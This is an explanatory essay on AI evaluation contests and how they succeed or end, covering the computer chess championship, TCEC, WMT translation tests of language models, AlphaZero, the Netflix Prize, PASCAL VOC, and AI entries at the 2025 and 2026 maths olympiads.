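Outsiders can download most chess programs and test them without the makers' help, as CASP entrants did with AlphaFold 2. They can send text to an online translation service and read the result, but they cannot run the software themselves or see how it works. The same is true of many frontier AI models. Outsiders could not test AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind announced in 2017, just as they could not test Schaft's robot.

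### Chess programs that anyone can run

Kaissa, a Soviet program, won the first World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm in 1974. The last took place in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, in October 2024. The organiser, the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), said it ended the championship because people could no longer beat the top programs, making them stronger had "no real research value", and most games between them ended in draws.

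The final results fit this description. Nine programs each played the other eight once. The two weakest lost 14 of the 17 games that had a winner. The other seven drew 18 of their 21 games against each other, and three programs shared the title.

Several of the best programs did not enter, although Schaeffer (2024) had announced in *2024 world computer chess championships* that most of the world's strongest programs would compete. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, was absent, though it had led the field for several years. Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish's main rival, and Komodo, which had won five championships in a row, were also absent. A program derived from Stockfish came sixth, but Stockfish's developers did not endorse its participation.

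Attending the World Computer Chess Championship was expensive. Human operators played the moves on physical boards, and the 1999 rules required at least one developer of each program to be there (Silver 1999, *WCCC-99 Rules*, reposted on a chess forum). By 2009 a team could send someone else, but it had to pay double the entry fee (ICGA, *17th World Computer Chess Championship Tournament Rules*). The attendance rule once helped prevent cheating. A contributor to the forum discussion *World Computer Chess Championship* recalled that the tournament director needed to watch the operators when a strong human player could still have helped a program. That danger disappeared once programs were far better than people, but teams still had to pay for travel.

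In 2010 the ICGA offered ten travel subsidies of €1,000. In 2017 it dropped the entry fee and offered four contestants €1,000 each, saying it hoped to attract the strongest programs, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *World Computer Chess Championship*. Only four programs entered in 2023. Besides cost, the entry rules were probably an obstacle, because each program had to be the original work of the people entering it, which is awkward for a project with many volunteer contributors.

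### How many games does a rating need?

Chess players compare strength with Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 3600 should therefore score 64% against one rated 3500. After a game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the rating body chooses. With K = 10, the weaker player would gain 6.4 points for a win.

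The ICGA put the ratings of the best programs at about 1600 in 1974 and 3600 in 2024. Its posters for the last championship, *World Computer Chess Championship*, listed the human champion, Magnus Carlsen, at 2831. By the Elo formula, he would score about one point in 85 games against a program rated 3600. This estimate is rough because people and programs seldom play each other and their ratings come from separate pools.

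The formula also works backwards, from a match score to a rating difference. A player who scores a share s of the points in a match is performing 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) rating points above the opponent. In the 2020 final of an online contest, Stockfish beat Leela by 53.5 to 46.5, with 23 wins, 16 losses and 61 draws, which gives it a lead of about 24 rating points. But if the games were independent, the standard error of Stockfish's score was 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for its lead then runs from about −18 to +67 rating points, so even 100 games could not settle which program was stronger.

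With the same share of draws, an eight-game tournament would leave an uncertainty of about 160 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 7,000 games. No event with human operators at physical boards could fit that many.

Volunteers can measure programs that they can download and run themselves. The Chess Engines Grand Tournament, a rating list with seven testers in 2017, has published results from more than a million games at one speed and more than two million at a faster one. Its testers start the programs from common opening positions and need no help from the developers. They can also include a program whose author would never travel to a tournament, as long as its licence allows this.

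The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the online contest in which Stockfish beat Leela, began in 2010. Its organisers run all the programs on their own powerful machines and broadcast the games around the clock. They also choose the opening positions. Otherwise, a program with a large library of memorised openings could steer towards safe, drawn games. At the 2023 world championship, Jonny ran on a cluster with 3,200 processor cores but drew every game, because its library contained only the main lines. *The future of computer chess tournaments* reports far fewer draws when organisers picked the starting positions. Like CASP, TCEC kept its test informative by making the problems harder.

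Running every program on the organisers' machines does not make conditions fully equal. Some programs need ordinary processors, while others, such as Leela, need graphics cards. In one 2020 season, TCEC gave the processor programs 88 cores and the graphics-card programs four cards, but there is no neutral way to decide how many cores equal one card. In the equal-hardware event at the 2023 world championship, the shared machine had a weak graphics card, which put Stoofvlees at a disadvantage.

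Long before the championship ended, the rating lists and TCEC had become better measures of programs that anyone can download. But the championship could also test machines that were not publicly available. In Hong Kong in 1995, a prototype of IBM's Deep Blue, which depended on special chips, lost to Fritz, a commercial program running on a personal computer. Two years later Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and IBM then retired it. The Hong Kong tournament provided much of the public evidence of how the machine compared with other programs.

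The ICGA, which ran the championship, also investigated who had written the programs, which can't be determined from games alone. In 2011 it concluded that Rybka's programmer had copied from two other programs, Crafty and Fruit, so it banned Rybka and took away the four titles the program had won from 2007 to 2010. A rating list would have measured Rybka's strength correctly whether or not its code was copied.

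### Translation services that anyone can query

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs an annual contest in which systems translate unseen documents and people judge the results. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced the 21st edition in March 2026. The organisers also include systems whose makers do not enter. According to WMT (2026), they released the texts on 18 June and gave entrants until 2 July to submit translations. During those two weeks, they also sent the texts to online translation services and popular language models, and saved the translations for the judges.

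WMT's earlier reports on the contest gave the online services anonymous labels such as "ONLINE-B". The organisers did not know how these services worked or what data they had been trained on, so they classed them as "unconstrained", along with entrants who had used any data they liked. They could not tell whether a service's high score came from a better method, more data or a larger model. The owner might also have a better system that it had not released. Because a company can change its service at any time, a score describes what customers received during those two weeks and may not describe what they receive a month later.

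But the saved translations do not change, and anyone can judge them again. This mattered in March 2018, when Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Microsoft had used the 2017 WMT test and defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual judges scored one sentence at a time. Microsoft published the translations but not the system.

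Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then showed some of the translations to professional translators. When the translators saw single sentences and judged how well each conveyed the meaning, they preferred the machine's version in 50% of cases and the human one in 41%. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the machine's version in 37% of cases and the human one in 52%. A sentence may read well on its own even if it gives a person or company a different name from the one in the sentence before.

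Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences came from English articles translated into Chinese for the test, and such text tends to be simpler. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's. Microsoft had met its own definition of parity, as it had in speech recognition, but the definition covered isolated sentences, and many of the test sentences were unusually easy.

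WMT fixed much of this in 2019, when it began using mostly texts originally written in the source language and letting judges see sentences in context for many language pairs. NIST's telephone tests no longer had an organiser who could make such changes.

### Language models in the translation contest

By 2025, general-purpose language models were among the best translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected the output of the other 24 themselves. One of the 24, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in the leading group for most of the language pairs that people judged. If the organisers had scored only the submissions, they would have missed one of the strongest systems available.

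Human judgement is slow, so in August 2025 the organisers published a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the ranking might favour systems that produce several translations and use a similar automatic score to choose among them. In 2026 the organisers decided not to publish a preliminary ranking.

An experiment from that year shows how badly automatic scores can fail. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) had seven models translate the contest's documents and used automatic scores to select the best version of each. A language detector then marked 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms involving Indonesian, but the rest were real errors. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The scores had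 rewarded fluent text even when it was in the wrong language.

Kanojia and colleagues added a penalty for translations in the wrong language, then entered the contest with the translations their method selected. Where the method chose a translation by a frontier model (GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), the human judges rated the results about as highly as the strongest entries. Elsewhere, the ratings were up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the frontier models were still among the best translators in 2026, at least compared with the smaller models in the experiment.

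People's scores are noisy too. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that when Tencent asked ten professional annotators to rate the same translations out of 100, the scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. If one such annotator scored each of 198 documents, disagreement between annotators alone would give the average score a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a lead of one or two points would mean little. WMT planned a contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which judges compare translations of the same text. This should help, because a strict judge will be strict with every system.

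After the contest, Tencent used the 2026 texts to compare newer models with its own, leaving out three of the 23 language pairs. Its main score averages the ratings of two AI judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a Qwen model from Alibaba. A second score comes from an OpenAI judge. The top five models in the table were allowed to reason before answering.

| System | DeepSeek and Qwen judges | OpenAI judge |
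|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Tencent's Hy-MT3 (largest version) | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek's model came first in a test it helped judge. Favouritism can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's judge also ranked the DeepSeek and Qwen models above OpenAI's own. But the judges ranked Gemini 4 Argon and Tencent's model in different orders, so the order of the top six is uncertain. The large gap between these six and Microsoft Translator is much more convincing, although part of it may come from the contest's new instructions on matters such as tone and format. A conventional translation service may be unable to follow them, and WMT counts ignoring them as an error.

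Tencent could make this comparison without permission from its rivals, but it reported the results itself and chose the judges. WMT also has ties to the companies it tests. Google, Microsoft, Tencent and the AI company Cohere help sponsor its test translations and human evaluation. Tom Kocmi, the contest's contact person, works at Cohere, and Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists him as the first author of the paper on Cohere's entry. Other people judge the translations, which limits how much an organiser could favour his own team, but he still helps decide which texts and models the contest includes.

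WMT may also cover closed systems less well in future. For 2026, the organisers planned to collect fewer closed models and more open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in all but a few language pairs. So even if outsiders can query a service, a neutral body may not keep testing it.

### A chess program that stayed private

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In a preprint of December 2017, DeepMind reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

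DeepMind set the conditions for both programs in the match. It used Stockfish 8, which was a year old, and gave each program a fixed one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had designed it to spend more time on difficult positions, which the fixed limit prevented. Tord Romstad, one of those developers, also objected that Stockfish's one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions was far too little for the 64 processor threads it was using. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's own AI chips, which made the two sides' computing power hard to compare. DeepMind published only ten of the games, all of them wins for AlphaZero.

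A year later, DeepMind answered many of these objections in the journal *Science*. In the new 1,000-game match, each program had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, which it could divide freely among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory, a set-up modelled on TCEC's. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won shorter matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening library.

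AlphaZero scored 57.5% in the main match, a lead of about 52 Elo points and roughly half its lead in the first match. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The critics were probably right that the first match overstated AlphaZero's advantage, but the two matches differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each objection mattered. AlphaZero still led under the fairer conditions, so any critics who expected those conditions to remove its lead were wrong.

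Outsiders could also test DeepMind's method. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero from the published description, and in May 2019 it beat Stockfish in a TCEC final, the first win there for a program based on a neural network. Because DeepMind did not run the contest, the result is strong evidence that a program could reach the top of chess by learning from its own games. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020 and has won every main TCEC event since.

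But Leela's results do not show how strong AlphaZero was. The two programs had different training and hardware, and they never met in a public match. DeepMind sponsored the last World Computer Chess Championship in 2024, but AlphaZero never competed in one. Stockfish's developers never got to choose the settings for a match against AlphaZero, and no independent tester could look for positions that AlphaZero played badly. Anyone can still download Stockfish 8 and recreate its side of the 2018 match, but only DeepMind could supply AlphaZero.

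## Why do competitions end, and is it always a loss?

The chess championship ended because its organisers thought researchers would learn nothing more from stronger programs. Other contests ended while they still had plenty to measure. A lawsuit and a regulator's questions stopped one, and another lost its main organiser in its final year. Some of these endings did their fields very little harm, usually because something else could already serve the same purpose.

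### The second Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. Netflix scored entries on two test sets and kept one of them private, as Kaggle later did. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) counts more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries. A team led by researchers at AT&T reached the target in June 2009.

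Netflix had replaced the customers' names with numbers. Two weeks after the release, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas circulated a paper showing that this did not protect the customers' identities. They compared the data with reviews that Netflix customers had posted publicly on the film website IMDb. If someone's public reviews matched a few of the ratings and dates in a numbered record, the rest of the record revealed what else that person had rated. As the privacy campaign group EPIC explained in *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010), knowing how and when a customer had rated six films was enough to identify that customer 99% of the time.

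Netflix nevertheless announced a sequel in August 2009, this time with demographic information about the customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, raised concerns that autumn, and a law firm sued under a federal law that bars video rental companies from publicly sharing what their customers watch. Netflix cancelled the contest on 12 March 2010. *Netflix Prize Update*, by its chief product officer, Hunt (2010), mentioned both the FTC and the lawsuit, while AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) attributed the cancellation to the lawsuit. Nobody established whether the sequel would have been illegal. Netflix settled the lawsuit, and Mithal (2010), the FTC official who closed the investigation, wrote that closing it did not mean there had been no violation.

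Netflix told the FTC that it would give any future data only to researchers who signed contracts limiting its use. That protects customers better, but a contest on those terms is not open to everyone. Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), they suggested an online system that would let researchers analyse the data without downloading it. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky replied below the letter that Netflix had no reason to go to the trouble. He guessed that hiring and vetting ten teams would have improved the predictions by 5% or 8%, which would have been close enough for the company. If he was right, the cancellation mainly hurt outside researchers, who rarely saw data on this scale.

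Netflix also soon cared less about what the first contest had measured. Orr and Kang report that the company never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Netflix had launched streaming in 2007, and by 2009 it could see when people paused a film or stopped watching, which was more informative than their star ratings. The sequel might have brought the contest up to date, since Hunt described its subject as the predictability of members' "movie watching behavior".

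### Contests that depend on a few people

PASCAL VOC, which ran from 2005 to 2012, tested how well software could recognise, locate and outline objects in photographs. From 2007 it used 20 kinds of object, including bicycles, sheep and sofas. Mark Everingham, a member of the project, died in 2012. His colleagues wrote on *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage* that the project would have been impossible without him, but they did not give his death as the reason for ending the contest.

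Falling participation may also have contributed. The outlining task had twelve entries in 2009, but only three organisations took part in 2012. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues suggest in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that existing methods had become so good that a newcomer with an original idea could hardly compete. But scores were still rising quickly, so the test was not saturated.

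Running the contest took a lot of work. Outlining an object could take ten times as long as drawing a box around it, and checking the labels eventually took about half of the annotators' time. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) gives the budget of a four-month contest in 2020 on operating power grids. It came to about €390,000: €170,000 for scientific expertise and design, €120,000 for engineering, €70,000 for data, and only €30,000 for prizes, travel and the conference. A sponsor who offers only the prize money therefore leaves others to cover most of the cost.

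Computer vision lost little when VOC ended, because the larger ImageNet challenge had been running alongside it since 2010. The VOC organisers also kept their scoring server open. They limited submissions and required an institutional email address to stop people from registering several times. The test could still measure a breakthrough in 2014, when researchers became much better at locating objects by combining features from a neural network with the 2012 winner's method of searching a picture.

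The Loebner Prize depended even more on one person. Hugh Loebner launched it in 1990 as a contest in which judges questioned people and computer programs and tried to tell them apart. In 2004 and 2005 he held it in his New York apartment. AISB, a British society for AI research, began organising it in 2014, and Loebner died in 2016. The contest ran three more times, so his death alone does not explain why it stopped after 2019.

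That last contest had no panel of judges and was part of a public event in Swansea. AISB (2019) announced that Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku had won for the fourth year in a row. Each year's prize went to the best program entered, however good or bad, so Mitsuku's victories did not show whether chatbots were improving. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had dismissed the contest as a publicity stunt. Researchers probably lost little when the contest ended.

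### When the test no longer fits

The ImageNet challenge lasted eight years, and the chess championship lasted fifty. Tests of language models have gone out of date faster. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, started its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and retired it in 2025, when its tests no longer suited the newest models. The company ran every model through the same tests on its own computers, so the models were compared under equal conditions, which developers' own reports often lack. But the questions were public, so the leaderboard offered little protection against contamination.

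Organisers can change a competition that has become too easy instead of ending it. CASP switched to harder proteins after AlphaFold 2, and the organisers of the online chess contest TCEC chose openings that led to fewer draws. The table compares the main series.

| Series | Years | Scorer | Funding | Why it ended or survived | What people used next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Computer Chess Championship | 1974–2024 | ICGA | Entry fees and sponsors | Organisers saw no research value left | TCEC and volunteer rating lists |
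| US tests of English speech recognition | 1987–2009 | NIST | US government | No reason given; the government's needs probably changed | Telephone test from 2000, scored by companies |
| Loebner Prize | 1990–2019 | Human judges | Crown Industries, at first | Reason unclear; founder died in 2016 | No direct successor |
| CASP | Since 1994 | Independent assessors | NIH, later a gift from DeepMind | Moved to harder targets | Still running |
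| DARPA contests for vehicles and robots | 2004–2007, 2013–2015 | DARPA | DARPA | Stopped after the final prizes | For cars, company reports and crash statistics |
| PASCAL VOC | 2005–2012 | Organisers | European Union | No reason given; main organiser died in 2012 | ImageNet and VOC's own server |
| WMT | Since 2006 | Human judges | Partly companies it tests | New texts every year | Still running |
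| Netflix Prize | 2006–2009 | Netflix | Netflix | A team won; privacy concerns stopped the sequel | Netflix's private data |
| ImageNet challenge | 2010–2017 | Organisers | Universities and companies | Errors had become very low | Kaggle and the public validation images |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2023–2025 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Tests no longer suited new models | Other leaderboards |

CASP and WMT, the two survivors, have a steady supply of new test material, which most of the others lacked. Laboratories keep working out new protein structures and people keep writing new texts, so the organisers don't have to invent questions. Both contests have also taken money from companies whose systems they test.

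### Do contests narrow research?

Some critics would regret the end of contests less. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture", in which nearly everyone works on one kind of method. Their term "benchmarking" covers contests as well as fixed tests. Scientists usually judge a new idea slowly, through peer review and use, and weigh its accuracy against other qualities such as simplicity and how much it explains. A contest replaces this process with a single number, available at once. When publication depends on a record score, a researcher's safest choice is to improve the leading method slightly.

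Koch and Peterson estimated the number of papers published on different methods from 1993 to 2018. The number on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, after the Toronto network's victory on ImageNet, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Researchers also gave less attention to qualities that the scores didn't measure. Papers used to include learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that could learn from few examples stood out. Tables that show only the final accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

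The VOC organisers had the same worry about their own contest. Everingham and colleagues call a loss of diversity in methods "the biggest risk" of running one. In the task of locating objects, a joint winner in 2008 and 2009 released its code, and the 2010 winner entered an enhanced version of that method. The organisers tried awarding prizes for novelty, but found it hard to judge objectively. They also proposed giving more weight to the images that the previous year's methods had got wrong.

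A contest could give extra weight to problems that the previous year's methods failed on. This would reward a team for solving what others could not, even if its system was still worse overall. Suppose last year's methods failed on 10 of 100 test images. This year, system A gets the 90 easier images and 2 of the hard ones right, while system B gets 80 and 8. If all images count equally, A wins by 92% to 88%, but if each hard image counts five times, B wins by 86% to 71%. The organisers would also have to publish the unweighted scores so that people could compare one year with the next. CASP accepted a similar trade-off in 2026 when it looked for proteins that AlphaFold 3 could not predict well.

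Orr and Kang compare benchmarking to a sport. In their account of the Netflix Prize, the leaderboard changed what entrants were trying to do, and in the final hours some kept refreshing the page to check their rank. The score did not reflect how hard it would be to run 104 algorithms for millions of customers. This is a fair criticism of what Netflix chose to measure but a weaker one of contests in general, because an organiser can include speed or cost in the score.

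### Was the contest to blame?

Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that contests were only part of the reason the field narrowed. For about 25 years after DARPA began its speech tests, several families of methods remained competitive and went in and out of fashion. The field narrowed only when graphics chips and very large data sets gave neural networks an advantage other methods could not match. By then companies had much more money to spend than governments. In 2022, according to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government. Executives and scientists at large companies told them that adding data and computing power was a safer investment than looking for a new idea.

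Ending a contest did not reverse the trend either. Koch and Peterson write that there were essentially no major innovations in neural network design between 2017 and 2021, the years just after the ImageNet challenge closed. Researchers still needed high scores to publish, so they kept competing on benchmarks, but without contest organizers to referee the results.

Contests have also helped unpopular methods win acceptance. In DARPA's first speech contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon University system that relied on hand-written rules. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won clearly the following year, when DARPA invited five more teams. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson similarly recalls that many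 researchers looked down on neural networks until they produced striking results on a benchmark that the whole field understood. The victory that Koch and Peterson associate with the start of the monoculture was also an upset.

The best argument for keeping a narrow measure is that outsiders who share it can correct it. In the early 1960s two researchers at Bell Laboratories asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punched cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of handwritten characters. When the Bell researchers tried it on their cards, it recognised 19.6%. Highleyman, one of the Bell researchers, mailed copies of the cards to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage, but warned that the collection was incomplete and that a proper standard would need more thought. Orr and Kang observe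 that people later forgot such warnings and treated the data as a standard. Still, anyone with the cards could check a rival's result or point out what the cards lacked.

Nobody outside Netflix could do the same for its recommendations after 2010. The company may have chosen a much better measure than star ratings, and it may have made new mistakes, but outsiders had no shared data they could use to find out.

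Sharing a measure lets people correct it, but someone still has to do the work. The VOC organisers revised the scoring of most of their tasks at least once. By contrast, the contractions in the answer key of the 2000 telephone test stayed wrong for about two decades, although every laboratory that used the test could see them.

### What the comparison leaves out

Most of the series in the table are famous, and organisers or historians wrote about them at length. *Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) says that organisers hold thousands of competitions each year and that many "shine briefly and are then forgotten". A contest that closed after two rounds because nobody entered would probably not appear in any history. The table therefore can't show how common each cause is, and it probably makes contests look more influential than they usually are.

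There are also few cases that separate the effect of closing a contest from the effect of saturation. If progress on ImageNet's photographs slowed after 2017, it was probably because few errors were left to remove, and a ninth contest would not have changed that. The telephone speech tests and VOC are more informative because both stopped while systems still had a lot of room to improve, and progress continued after both. Speech researchers, who had no replacement, spent more than a decade on calls recorded for the 2000 test, whereas vision researchers already had ImageNet. This suggests that having a successor matters more than keeping any particular contest running, but it compares only two cases, and ImageNet also gave researchers far more training data than VOC had.

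## What happened when AI companies came to the mathematics olympiad?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students that began in 1959, was a ready-made neutral test of mathematical reasoning for AI companies. It already had new problems every July and experienced people to mark the answers. Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal score in 2024, DeepMind and OpenAI each announced gold in 2025, and two Chinese companies announced full marks in 2026. But the olympiad had written its rules for students sitting an exam, and they did not cover AI companies using data centres.

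### How the olympiad marks a proof

Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants write out proofs, and each proof earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum is 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the participating countries propose problems that no other competition has used, and the team leaders choose six from a confidential shortlist. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not calculators.

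Before the exam, the markers, called coordinators, write a scheme for each problem that sets the points for each kind of partial progress. The olympiad does not publish these schemes. After the exam, the coordinators and each team's leader read that team's work separately, then meet to agree on the points. If they can't agree, they take the dispute to the head marker for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to a vote of all the leaders.

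Evan Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes working as a coordinator in both years. In 2024 he worked on a problem about a snail trying to get past hidden monsters in a grid. His group spent most of a day drafting the first version of the marking scheme, and most answers then earned 0, 1 or 7 points. In 2025 he wished the scheme had covered some cases that came up, such as a student who gave the wrong constant because of a small, easily fixed mistake. Several times he had to call over the head marker to assure a team leader that the scheme was that strict.

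An outsider without the marking scheme can therefore only estimate what an incomplete answer would have earned. A complete, correct proof is much easier to judge, because it should earn all 7 points under any sensible scheme. If a company publishes its proof, any competent mathematician can check it.

### Two ways to score 35

DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024 by solving four of the six problems. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so there was little doubt that the proofs were correct. But the systems took two to three days, while students had nine hours in total.

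In 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI used language models that read the problems as the students did and wrote ordinary proofs. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal. Olympiad coordinators marked DeepMind's answers. OpenAI was outside the official process and asked three former medallists to mark its answers.

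OpenAI announced its score first, on the weekend the olympiad ended, while DeepMind waited until the Monday. The Express Tribune reported that the olympiad had asked the companies it was working with to publish on 28 July, a week after DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited for permission out of respect for the students. Willison quotes a reply from OpenAI's Noam Brown saying the company had spoken to a member of the IMO board before announcing. The dispute was about courtesy and has no bearing on whether either score was right.

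OpenAI's choice of its own markers looks more serious because it is an example of the self-assessment trap, but it probably did little harm in this case. Both companies published their proofs, and a score of 35 for five solved problems means full marks on each, with no partial credit. Readers who checked some of the proofs thought they deserved full marks, although OpenAI's were oddly written.

It was much harder to find out how the models had produced the proofs. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, the amount of computing power they had used or whether people had been involved. This applied to DeepMind as well as OpenAI. Coordinators had marked DeepMind's answers, but no invigilator had watched its model produce them.

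Without formal rules, each company could decide what counted as taking the test, and OpenAI and DeepMind made different but defensible choices. OpenAI said that its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. DeepMind kept to the same time limit but gave its model, a version of Gemini, some general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. The olympiad also set no limit on how many attempts a system could make at once, so companies could use the best-of-many selection described earlier.

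"Official" marking could mean different things. One coordinator complained online that representatives of AI companies had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot. Marking at a party skips the confidential marking scheme and the discussions that keep scores consistent. This is one person's account and does not name the companies, so it is not evidence against DeepMind's score. But it shows why a company that said coordinators had checked its answers also needed to explain how they had checked them.

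Companies could also keep poor results to themselves, and outsiders could not tell a company whose model got 0 from one that had never tried. Students cannot hide their results because the IMO publishes their scores by name. Its *Team Score Distribution* shows that two of the six members of the American team, which came second in 2026, got 0 on the second problem.

### What public models scored

*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on mathematics competition problems soon after each competition, to limit contamination. At the time, it covered about 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. For problems with a single final answer, MathArena checks the answer. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena*, judges award points for proofs criterion by criterion. The project publishes its code, its data and the models' responses, so readers can see the failures as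 well as the successes.

The public models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad. DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 83% on the same problems with models that outsiders could not use, and OpenAI said it would not release one with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Readers therefore needed MathArena's results to see what customers could get that July, and the companies' announcements to see how far the leading laboratories had got. The gap probably reflects both better models and more computing power, but nobody outside the companies could work out how much each contributed.

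Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold-medal scores revealed little new about AI progress. In March 2025, no model had done well on the US national olympiad, but its author wrote at the time that available models already had much of what they needed to solve many of the problems, and that small improvements might be enough. By May, DeepMind's Deep Think had solved one of these problems, rated 30 on a scale of olympiad difficulty. By July, the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve an IMO problem rated 25 when credited with the best of four attempts.

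The March prediction makes this more than hindsight. Still, it is hard to test whether a model can do something it has not yet done, and few people would have been confident in March that the remaining improvements would come by July. Chen was impressed by the progress since 2024, when DeepMind's system relied on Lean. Chen's view is compatible with Epoch AI's, because Chen was comparing one year with another and Epoch AI was looking at a change over a few months.

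The choice of problems is a better reason not to read much into the score. Chen found the first five problems surprisingly accessible and the sixth brutal. Among the students, 45 tied on 35 points. Any AI system that could solve the first five problems but not the sixth would also have scored 35, whether it had barely managed the fifth or could have solved a much harder one. DeepMind's and OpenAI's equal scores therefore do not show that their models were equally good.

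### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, and 7 of the 666 students got full marks. Within days, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, announced that their AI systems had also got full marks. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the test had strictly prohibited human intervention and that the olympiad's organisers had marked the answers.

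This was an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI could claim gold without official marking. But the companies' statements are the main public account of the conditions. Neither the IMO's general regulations nor its 2026 regulations mention AI entrants, so any agreement with the companies must have been made separately. Neither company is reported to have had an observer to check that it followed the ban on human help.

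The systems differed from ordinary chatbots. Huawei took part at the olympiad's special invitation, according to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT168. The company entered an agent built for competitions, not a general-purpose model. The agent could use algebra software and geometric drawing software, which students may not bring into the exam room.

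Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, attributed Xiaohongshu's score to dots-note-3.0, a test version of the lightest model in a new family. The company promised to let people download the model and released a preview in August, but DataNorth AI's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that a different system had scored 42. Xiaohongshu had used a branch of the model inside a special harness, which wrote proofs, evaluated them with tools and repeatedly improved them. The company had promised a full technical report within a week of the launch, but had not published it by 17 August. Its download page, Dots Studio's *dots3-note-prev*, does not mention the olympiad. Anyone can test the released model, but the result would reveal little about the system that got full marks.

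Other people tested public models on the same problems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. Das had an interest in the result because Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but that doesn't easily explain the favourable scores he reported for Anthropic's rivals.

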